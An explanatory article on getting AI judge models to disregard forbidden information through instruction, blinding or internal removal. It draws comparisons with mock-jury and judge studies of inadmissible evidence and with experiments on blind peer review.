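# Making AI evaluators disregard information: instruction, blinding and internal removal

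## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to disregard information?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or decides about something, such as an answer, a scientific paper or a job applicant. A large language model that evaluates text is usually called a judge model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. A judge can give one response a score, say from 1 to 10. It can compare two responses and pick the better one. Or it can score a response against a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable.

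Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues note in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) that developers use judge models to produce training signals for other models, to moderate content and to decide whether a draft needs more revision. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a major AI research conference, gave every paper under full review an AI-written review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. It gave no scores or recommendations, and only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey thought it had changed their view of a paper.

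In hiring, an evaluator's verdict is often final. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications scored between 2018 and 2022 by classifiers from one vendor, pymetrics. The classifiers, which were not language models, scored applicants on how they played online games. They recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants without further human review.

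Every evaluation by an AI has rules, written or not, about what may affect the verdict. Forbidden information is information that those rules exclude, whether or not it is true or useful for prediction. Suppose a judge model is grading a student's answer out of ten, and its prompt contains the question, the answer, a marking scheme and a note that an earlier grader gave the answer a 3. The note may be there by accident. For instance, systems that revise a draft over several rounds can leave the record of the last round in the next judge's prompt. But whoever asked for a second grade wanted an independent one, and a grade that moves towards 3 because the first was a 3 partly repeats the first grade. In tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, seven of the eight judge models graded lower on average when the prompt contained a low earlier score.

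There are three ways to make the judge disregard the line. Instruction leaves the line in the prompt and adds a sentence telling the judge to ignore it, which works with any model that takes text. Blinding deletes the line before the judge receives the prompt, so a person or program must first find it. Internal removal, or ablation, leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers the model computes as it reads, so that they no longer carry the earlier score. This requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell the use of their models over the internet do not normally give.

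A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts vary roughly along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. One simple way to find a direction for gender is to run pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the example as "she" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. If the probe then does well on new examples, the information is present, though the model may not use it to reach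 a verdict. If the probe does no better than chance, the information is either gone or present in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. This doesn't remove the information, because it moves the "he" and "she" cases by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

### Where the information sits

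In the grading case, the earlier score is written out in the input, so all three remedies can act on it. Blinding is the easiest, because a line that the judge never receives cannot affect the grade. An instruction demands more, because the judge has to process the line, recognise it as off limits and then grade as if it were missing. A model may manage the second step without the third. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand part of what went on around them. Most of the 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) correctly identified what their character could perceive, but in most replies the open-weight models still used information that the character lacked. Most of the six proprietary models used only what their character could perceive, so the task is at least possible.

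Now suppose someone cuts the line, but the student's answer opens with thanks for the comments on the first attempt and a promise that the worst mistakes are gone. The judge can infer that the first grade was poor. This is called leakage, where the evaluator infers forbidden information from what remains visible. Blinding prevents it only as far as the editor can find every clue, and some clues may be part of the work the judge has to grade. The pymetrics games carried no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each of its classifiers, yet Bommasani and colleagues found clear racial disparities in the recommendations. The classifiers may not have reconstructed anyone's race, since a habit of play that is more common in one group would be enough to produce such disparities.

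An instruction can also cover inferences ("do not guess at the earlier grade either"), but it doesn't give the judge a list of clues to avoid. In theory, internal removal has an advantage here because it targets the conclusion instead of the clues. If the model represents "the first grade was low" along one direction, deleting that direction should work no matter which sentence revealed the grade.

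The third place is the model itself. The student's answer may come from a published collection of marked essays that the judge model saw in training, in which case the prompt contains no score to delete. Blinding can then only remove the cue that triggers recall. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) swaps the names in a text so that a model cannot connect the text with events it learned about in training. A more drastic option is to blind the training itself, which requires training a new model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) used software to anonymise names in the training text before any model learned from it. Although the software missed 10–13% of the mentions, the models answered factual questions from memory at close to chance. Internal removal can in principle act on a recalled fact when it appears in the activations, provided that somebody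 has located it there.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that telling models to disregard knowledge from training only partly works. They gave nine models forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have forecast events covered by their training data no better than events too recent to be in it. The instruction closed 48% of that gap in performance. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contain so much about topics such as elections.

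Li and colleagues checked whether the recent questions were just harder by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September. On events after both models' training data ended, the two did about equally well.

### Irrelevant information and barred information

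An earlier score might be forbidden because it is worthless or despite being useful, and the difference affects what is lost by disregarding it. The law of evidence makes a similar distinction. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out one standard account, on which evidence is relevant if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose the blood at a crime scene is type A, the accused has type A blood, and so does half the suspect population. If the accused is guilty, the probability of finding type A is 1; if innocent, it is 0.5. The ratio is 2:1, so the blood is relevant. A ratio of 1:1 would make it irrelevant. But an American judge may still exclude relevant evidence, for instance because it would take up too much time or unduly prejudice the jury.

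A random earlier score has a likelihood ratio of 1:1. Good and bad answers are equally likely to have been given a 3, so a judge loses no information by ignoring it. A competent earlier grader's score is informative, because bad answers get 3s more often than good ones do. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who used random scores, acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual judgments are noisy. The reason to disregard an informative score is procedural. A second grader who relies on the first may well grade more accurately, but the two grades can then no longer be used to check each other.

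The other main reason to bar predictive information is fairness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), American lenders could not use aggregate statistics on how likely any category of people was to have children, even if those statistics might have predicted missed payments well. Lenders could use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it did not count against the elderly.

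The current US lending rule, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, contains something like two of the three remedies. A lender may generally consider any information it has obtained, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis, which works like an instruction. A lender also may not obtain certain information, which works like blinding.

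### The blinded verdict and three measures

An evaluator has disregarded a piece of information, such as an earlier score, if it gives the same verdict it would have given without it. It may have used the information even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Nobody can observe what verdict a human grader would have given without the information once they have read it, because they can't unread it. With a model, researchers can easily delete the information from the input and run the same model again. The verdict it then gives is called the blinded verdict.

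Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same when the information is removed. A judge model can give different scores on two runs of the same prompt, so an average over several runs is a better baseline than a single run. This method can't produce a blinded verdict for knowledge from training, because no one can rerun a model without part of its training, so Li and colleagues had to compare old questions with new ones.

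Two measures follow. The group gap is the difference in average verdicts between cases that differ only in the forbidden information. The distance from the blinded verdict takes each case separately: it is the average absolute difference between the verdict $v_i$ and the blinded verdict $b_i$,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i - b_i|.$$

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this second measure to test instructions about race and gender.

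A small example shows how much the two can differ. A judge gives two answers blinded scores of 6 and 4. Each answer comes with a high earlier score in group A and a low one in group B.

| | A, first answer | A, second answer | B, first answer | B, second answer | Group gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier score visible | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
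| Visible, with an instruction to ignore it | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 |

With the earlier score visible, every grade moves one point towards it, so the distance is 1. Group A averages 6 and group B averages 4, a gap of 2. After the instruction, both groups average 5 and the gap disappears, but the individual grades are now 2, 2, 3 and 3 points away from those given without the earlier score, which raises the distance to 2.5. In group B, the weaker answer now gets a higher grade than the stronger one. With a pass mark of 6, the visible score causes one wrong decision out of four, because the first answer in group B fails, and after the instruction there are two. Measured by the gap alone, the instruction would look completely successful.

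The reverse cannot happen, because if the distance is zero, every verdict equals its blinded verdict and the gap is also zero. More generally, when the groups are of equal size, the gap is at most twice the distance. The gap reaches that limit in the second row of the table because the error consists entirely of a constant upward shift for one group and a constant downward shift for the other.

Averages can also hide a difference between groups when they combine different kinds of decisions. Across all its recommendations, pymetrics gave a favourable one to 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American guidelines treat a statistically significant difference as adverse impact. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against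 Black applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account of the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out in the average. A group gap in the strict sense can only be measured by an experiment that changes the forbidden information and nothing else, whereas these figures compare real applicants, who differ in more than race.

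Neither measure shows whether the blinded verdict was accurate. That requires a third measure, which compares the verdict with an independent standard, such as expert graders' marks or what later happened. Suppose experts give the two answers 7 and 5. The blinded judge was then a point too harsh on both. In group B, the low earlier score pushed the judge two points off. In group A, the high earlier score moved it to exactly the right grades, though for a bad reason, so a verdict can move away from the blinded one and towards the truth.

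Something similar happens with real documents. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the chance of a credit downgrade. Its scores predicted downgrades over the next twelve months better when it read the full transcripts than when it read anonymised ones. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so memory of the outcomes is an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that anonymising removed useful context. News that a firm will lay off 10,000 people has different implications for a struggling retailer and a profitable technology company, but the two announcements look alike once the name and number are masked. The researchers attribute about 40% of the loss to supporting passages that the model stopped citing or replaced with others,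 and the remaining 60% or so to passages that it cited both times but judged differently once the names and numbers were gone.

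## Do jurors and judges disregard evidence when told to?

American courts have long relied on instructing jurors to disregard information that should not affect a verdict. Evidence is inadmissible when a court's rules bar it from counting towards the decision. Some of these rules exist to make verdicts more accurate. For instance, courts limit the use of old criminal convictions because jurors might judge someone with a record too harshly. Other rules protect something outside the trial, even if accuracy suffers. Courts exclude what a client tells a lawyer in confidence, for example, because clients would otherwise be afraid to speak openly.

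Where they can, courts blind jurors to evidence they should disregard by keeping it from them. But a witness may blurt something out, or a juror may have read about the case in the news. The court could then start again with a new judge and jury, but the judge usually just tells the jurors to disregard what they learned (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*). The law professor David Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, distinguishes this instruction from a limiting instruction, which lets jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another. For example, they might consider a past conviction when deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not as a sign that he committed this crime too. Courts presume that jurors follow both kinds of instruction. In 1949, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that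 all practising lawyers knew the idea behind this presumption was "unmitigated fiction".

Researchers have tested the presumption mainly with mock trials, in which volunteers, often students, read, hear or watch an invented case and say how they would vote. The full design has three groups: jurors who never learn of the disputed evidence, jurors who receive it as ordinary evidence, and jurors who receive it and then hear the judge rule it inadmissible. The first group provides the blinded verdict, but only as an average. Because each group contains different people, researchers can compare conviction rates between groups but can't measure how far any one juror's verdict is from that juror's own blinded verdict.

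### Mock jurors

In 1997, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers had college students read a summary of a weak murder case against a man accused of killing his estranged wife and a male neighbour (described in Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005, *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*). Of those who read only this, 24% voted guilty. Others also read that the police had recorded the man incriminating himself in a phone call to a friend. Of these students, 79% voted guilty when the judge admitted the recording over the defence's objection, and 55% did when the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant. When the judge excluded it because the recording was too poor to make out what anyone said, 24% voted guilty, the same as among students who never knew about the call.

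A simple ratio expresses how much of the evidence's effect an instruction removes. If $N$ is the conviction rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, $A$ the rate when the judge admits it and $X$ the rate when the judge excludes it, then

$$R = \frac{A - X}{A - N}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means that the instruction worked completely on average, 0 that it did nothing, and a negative value that it backfired. $R$ is 24/55, or 0.44, for the missing warrant and 1 for the inaudible recording. The warrant result is close to what Li and colleagues found when they told forecasting models to ignore what they knew, where the instruction closed 48% of the gap.

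However, the recording the students disregarded was worthless as evidence, while the one they only partly disregarded was convincing but inadmissible.

In an experiment from 1959, Dale Broeder played a recording of a car accident trial to 30 mock juries. Juries that heard the driver had no insurance awarded the injured woman $33,000 on average. Juries that heard he was insured awarded $37,000. Juries that heard he was insured, followed by an objection and an instruction to disregard it, awarded $46,000. Broeder thought the objection and instruction had drawn attention to the insurance. With so few juries, a couple of generous ones could account for much of the difference, but several later researchers also found that such instructions backfired.

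Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply more if the judge gives a reason for the exclusion. The analysis also found that evidence gains weight when one side objects and the judge then admits it. Kassin and Sommers's figure of 79% came after an unsuccessful objection, so the recording might have persuaded fewer students without one. If the figure had been 70%, for example, $R$ for the missing warrant would have been 0.33 instead of 0.44.

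The kind of reason a judge gives for excluding evidence seems to matter more than whether the judge gives one. Kerri Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the law behind the ruling, but disregarded a past conviction only when the judge gave no explanation.

More recent experiments raise doubts about which evidence jurors need to be told to disregard. Engel and colleagues published their plans in advance, then asked 1,432 Americans online to decide whether a man was guilty of theft, or in some versions of theft and arson. The researchers expected his criminal record to count against him and wanted to compare ways of preventing this. But they never found a significant effect of the record, whether a co-worker or a police officer mentioned it and whether he had been a suspect or a convict. An unauthorised wiretap, by contrast, strongly increased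 guilty verdicts.

They then tried four ways to counter the wiretap's influence: simply telling jurors to ignore it, acknowledging that this was hard but encouraging them to try, stressing why it mattered for a fair trial, and offering a cash bonus for giving the same verdict as most of the people who had never heard the wiretap. These remedies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The result for criminal records shows why experiments that leave out one of the three arms can mislead. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour made them less likely to convict, but inadmissible evidence against him made no significant difference. The jurors may have obeyed the instruction when it protected the defendant, or the evidence against him may have been too weak to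 change verdicts even if admitted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no jurors saw a version in which the judge admitted the evidence.

### Sitting judges

A judge who tries a case without a jury both rules on whether evidence is admissible and decides the case. Courts generally presume that judges can disregard evidence they have excluded. Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 sitting judges at five conferences, using a questionnaire with several invented cases. For each case, some judges saw a piece of inadmissible information and others did not. Those who saw it either read a reminder that it was inadmissible or had to rule on whether to admit it.

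| Information | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
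| Sexual history of the complainant | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a murder weapon found in a search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

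In the settlement case, a teacher had lost an arm after a truck hit him, and the judge had to decide how much to award for his pain and suffering. The demands acted as anchors, numbers that pull an estimate towards them. Very large awards exaggerate the effect on the averages, but the median also fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1,000,000 with the high one. The fraud convictions had a weaker, only marginally significant effect.

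Where judges ruled on the evidence themselves, the last column of the table leaves out those who admitted it. For the conversation with the lawyer, 12 of 36 judges did. The judges who admitted evidence probably found it more persuasive than their colleagues did, so the table may understate its influence. Even so, judges who had just ruled the conversation confidential were about half as likely to find for the plaintiff as judges who didn't know about it.

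The last two rows are the surprising ones. In the search case, a police officer believed he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to give him a warrant. Others learned that he had already searched the boot and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. In the robbery case, the suspect asked twice for a lawyer, but the police kept questioning him, and he wrote a confession with details they had not told him. Fifty-three of the 54 judges who read the confession excluded it, and they convicted at nearly the same rate as judges who had never seen it.

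The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In the search case, it had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points. The judges were probably swayed less in that case than they were by the sexual history, but they may still have been swayed somewhat.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains the two exceptions, because judges presumably take lawyer-client confidentiality just as seriously. They note that higher courts were more likely to review these two decisions than the others. In the search case, judges may also have followed a rule of thumb, such as rejecting any vague report of a smell. In the robbery case, they may have believed the confession and compensated by demanding stronger proof from the rest of the evidence. The conviction rate would then be right on average,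 even if some judges reached the wrong verdict.

Fewer studies compare judges directly with laypeople. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos found in 1994 that evidence of a defendant's safety improvements after an accident influenced both groups about equally, although they were legally required to ignore it.

### Cannot or will not?

One common explanation for these failures is that people cannot keep a thought out of their minds by trying. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of it more than once a minute. The effort also made them think of it more often later, when they were free to. Wegner proposed that people have to keep a forbidden thought available to check that they are not thinking it. This checking is most likely to bring the thought back when people are tired or busy with something else.

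This can't be the main reason jurors use inadmissible evidence. In the experiment by Kassin and Sommers, the students read about the same phone call and got the same order to disregard it. If their problem had been keeping the call out of their minds, a bad recording should not have made it easier to disregard. Sklansky adds that judges rarely ask jurors to forget evidence, only to leave it out of their reasoning. A juror can keep thinking about a confession and still vote not guilty.

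However, how well jurors disregard evidence depends partly on how memorable it is. In two experiments reported in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009), mock jurors successfully ignored neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. The strength of the rest of the case matters too. In a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues, an inadmissible recording influenced jurors when the other evidence was weak, but had no effect when the other evidence was strong.

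Another explanation is that information changes how people understand everything else, so discarding it later doesn't undo its effect. The best-known case is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome reinterpret what came before and think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. A 1994 experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt shows that such effects can persist after the information is withdrawn. Students rated how nice a teaching assistant was, from one to ten. Those who had heard nothing bad about her gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard something bad gave her 6.58. When the woman who told the story added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, the average was 6.71. When she said she had confused the assistant with someone else, it was 8.09.

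By the same ratio as before, the request for discretion removed about 5% of the damage and the correction about 55%. Nearly half of the effect remained after the correction, even though it's hard to see why anyone would want to mark the assistant down for what another person had done. This is good evidence that people were unable to disregard the information. But hindsight bias in particular does not explain the results for judges. They showed it in other studies, for instance when estimating how predictable the outcome of an appeal had been, but not when they learned what was in the boot of the car.

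A third account is that people can ignore the information but don't want to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, repeated classic experiments on hindsight bias and asked participants whether the information they "should" ignore would make their answers more accurate. About 70% thought it would. In another experiment, participants predicted how someone else would answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers first asked them whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, then gave it to some of them at random. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias. The researchers did not randomly assign who was willing to use the answer, so those who were unwilling may also have been better at ignoring information.

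The next experiment used the phone call again, with 571 participants. Again, more people voted guilty when the call was excluded for lack of a warrant than when it was excluded for poor recording quality, and participants' wish to use the information statistically accounted for the difference. Guilty votes fell when the judge also explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants. That explanation should not have helped if jurors had been unable to ignore the call.

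Unwillingness also fits the videotaped trial, in which jurors used excluded evidence to acquit a man but apparently not to convict him. It fits the settlement case less well. Wistrich and colleagues argue that no sense of justice would lead a judge to award a maimed teacher less because he had asked for little and more because he had asked for a lot. A judge could treat the amount he asked for as evidence of his losses, but that is a poor reason to nearly triple the average award. Unwillingness also doesn't easily explain why the bias persisted when Engel and colleagues offered people a cash bonus for giving the blinded verdict. Perhaps the bonus was too small to outweigh the wish to punish a guilty man, or perhaps people who had heard the wiretap could no longer guess how the case looked to those who hadn't.

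The remaining explanation is reactance, the urge to resist an order that seems to restrict one's freedom. It predicts that a more forceful instruction will do worse. Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery found this in a 1977 experiment, where mock jurors ignored a police officer's excluded testimony only if the judge did not go on to admonish them. Sklansky objects that the judge's stated reason for excluding it was bizarre, namely that the officer's stakeout did not legally extend to what he saw the defendant do. In a 2008 experiment by Linda Demaine, an elaborate instruction worked and a minimal one did not, which is the opposite of what reactance predicts. Excluded evidence also influenced judges, even though in most of their cases they had excluded it themselves and so had no one else's order to resist.

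How much people disregard information depends heavily on why it was excluded, and unwillingness to disregard it best explains this. But the information often still has some influence even when people have every reason to disregard it. A better explanation for this remaining influence is that the information has already changed how they see the case.

A remedy that weakens belief in the evidence should therefore do more than an order to ignore it. Steven Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson reported in 1997 that incriminating news reports or inadmissible testimony turned mock jurors against the defendant whether or not they were told to disregard them. The effect shrank or disappeared when the jurors had grounds to suspect the motives of whoever had revealed the information. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) reports an experiment that tested every combination of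 four measures: raising suspicion, giving a substantive reason for the exclusion, having jurors commit to disregarding the evidence, and having them write advice for future jurors. All four together worked best. In a second experiment, which used an invented murder trial, jurors who received all four measures convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups.

A lower conviction rate is an improvement only until it matches the rate among jurors who never heard the evidence. Below that, the package would be biasing jurors in favour of the defendant. Sommers and Kassin found this kind of overcorrection in 2001, mostly among jurors who enjoy thinking hard. Raising suspicion is also an ethical problem when the evidence is sound, because a judge who casts doubt on a true confession misleads the jury about the facts to make it follow the rules.

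### What mock trials can and cannot show

Sklansky argues that instructions to disregard evidence work imperfectly, but much better than lawyers and scholars believe. He lists 33 published studies with mock jurors. Some found that instructions worked, some that they failed, and about five that they backfired or that objecting drew attention to the evidence. Researchers have hardly ever replicated a specific result. Evidence that instructions work has also been easy to overlook. A 1973 study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction eliminated the effect of a past conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors reported that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, had worked slightly, or had not worked at all.

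Several common flaws in the experiments make instructions look worse than they are. Some researchers compared instructed jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. This comparison shows whether an instruction removes all of the evidence's effect, but not whether it removes some of it. Others used instructions that made little sense. In a bank robbery case, the judge told jurors to use the defendant's past trial only as far as it helped to identify the robber, which practically invited them to reason that he had done it before. Some researchers also treated the lack of a statistically significant benefit as proof that there was none. It would be the same mistake to treat the two cases in which judges seemed to succeed as proof that they did. Journals are also less likely to publish inconclusive results, which may further distort the record.

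Most of these mock jurors never deliberated. Sklansky expects discussion to help, because jurors who reason aloud can remind each other what to leave out. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer found in 1994 that an instruction seemed fully effective among jurors who deliberated but only partly effective among those who decided alone. Deliberation changed the jurors' verdicts without changing what they privately believed. Judged by their verdicts, these jurors still disregarded the evidence, but an experiment that asked only whether they thought the defendant committed the crime would miss the effect. The findings are mixed, however. Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1970s study by Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob in which deliberation increased the effect of a past conviction.

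Sklansky mainly argues that an instruction can be useful even if it doesn't restore the exact verdict the jury would otherwise have reached. If a rule exists to stop jurors from giving hearsay too much weight, it is enough that they give it less, and if a rule exists to discourage illegal police searches, it is enough that the results usually don't help the prosecution. This argument is persuasive for small effects but less so for the phone call, where the conviction rate after the instruction was still 31 percentage points higher than among people who never knew of the call. The Supreme Court has refused to rely on instructions for some confessions. It held in *Jackson v. Denno* (1964) that jurors cannot be trusted to ignore a confession later ruled inadmissible, and in *Bruton v. United States* (1968) that they cannot be trusted to use a confession against one defendant but not another.

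Mock trials can't establish how large the effects are in real ones. Researchers often balance the evidence in the invented case so that a single piece can change the verdict, whereas a real jury may hear days of testimony. Sklansky reports that comparisons of real and mock jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. But a mock verdict sends nobody to prison, so mock jurors may find it easier than real jurors to acquit a robber on principle. Real trials also lack a comparison group, because no second jury hears the same case without the confession.

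For judges, Wistrich and colleagues recommend blinding instead of better instructions. One judge would run the settlement talks and resolve disputes over documents, and another, who doesn't know what came up there, would decide the case. Some American federal courts already divide the work roughly this way. The main drawback is that two judges have to learn the same case.

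## Does hiding authors' names from peer reviewers make reviews fairer?

Scientific journals can blind reviewers by removing the authors' names from papers, which takes fewer resources than dividing a case between two judges. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* was the first journal to require a detachable cover page for this purpose.

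In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field whether it should publish a paper. Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Under double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) cites a survey of 553 journals in 18 disciplines, in which 58% of the journals used double-blind review and 37% used single-blind.

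Publication records alone can't show whether names sway reviewers. In 1971, Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton reported that *The Physical Review* had accepted 91% of papers by physicists in the leading departments and 72% of those from other universities. Reviewers may have favoured the leading departments, or those departments may have written better papers. Comparing a journal before and after it changes its policy isn't much better, because other things change too. After *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding names, the share of its papers with a female first author rose by 7.9%, but a later analysis found that the increase was not unusual for journals in the field.

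In a 1982 experiment, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 papers by psychologists at prestigious departments and sent them back to the journals that had published them, with invented authors from obscure institutions. Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine rejected the paper, often for "serious methodological flaws". Reviewers may have looked down on the unknown authors. But reviewers also disagree a lot about the same paper, and Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison.

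A better experiment has similar reviewers judge the same paper at the same time, with only some of them seeing the author's name. Such experiments are rare, partly because authors usually can't submit a paper to two places at once, as *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out. In these experiments, as in the mock trials, researchers can only compare group averages.

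### One paper, two names

The economist and Nobel laureate Vernon Smith wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. For the study *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. In the three main groups, the invitation named no author. One group received a manuscript that named only Inoua, another received one that named only Smith, and the third received one that named neither.

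| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The remaining reviewers asked for a major revision. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, even though every reviewer had the same ones. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't find the authors by searching for it.

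In ordinary single-blind review, though, reviewers may learn an author's name before they agree to take part, so the experiment included two further groups whose invitations named an author. Of the researchers who replied, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was by Inoua when they accepted judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. They were still harsher than reviewers who saw no name, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a famous name helps than that an unknown one hurts.

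Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a similar test at an orthopaedics journal, described in Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). They invented a paper, planted five subtle errors in it and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, against 68% of those who didn't. The two groups found similar numbers of errors. In a 1998 study at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Fiona Godlee and colleagues also found that hiding authors' names didn't change how many of eight planted weaknesses reviewers caught. The famous names seem to have made reviewers more forgiving without making them read less carefully.

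Both experiments used a single paper and some of the most famous authors in the field. They show that names can matter a great deal, but most submissions come from people whose names mean little to a reviewer.

### Real submissions judged both ways

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested a whole conference. WSDM is a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split its reviewers into two groups and showed the authors' names to only one of them. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. In simplified form, they modelled the probability $p$ that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance as

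$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 w.$$

Here $q$ is the paper's quality as scored by the two reviewers who didn't see the names, and $w$ is 1 if the paper has a famous author and 0 if not. If reviewers ignored fame, $\beta_2$ would be zero. The estimate was 0.49, so a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by $e^{0.49}$, or 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for an author from a top university and 2.10 for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A famous author would raise a one-in-three chance of a favourable review to 45%, and an author from one of those companies would raise it to 51%. The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

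However, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), showed that this method can find bias where there is none, because $q$ is a poor measure of quality. The scores of two anonymous reviewers for the same WSDM paper had a correlation of only 0.38. Suppose that famous authors write better papers on average. If a famous and an unknown author's papers get the same middling $q$, the famous author's paper is more likely to have been unlucky with its reviewers. Another pair of reviewers would tend to score it higher, even if they paid no attention to names, and the difference would appear in the model as an effect of fame. In some simulations without bias, the test found bias at least half the time, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time. Adding papers made this worse.

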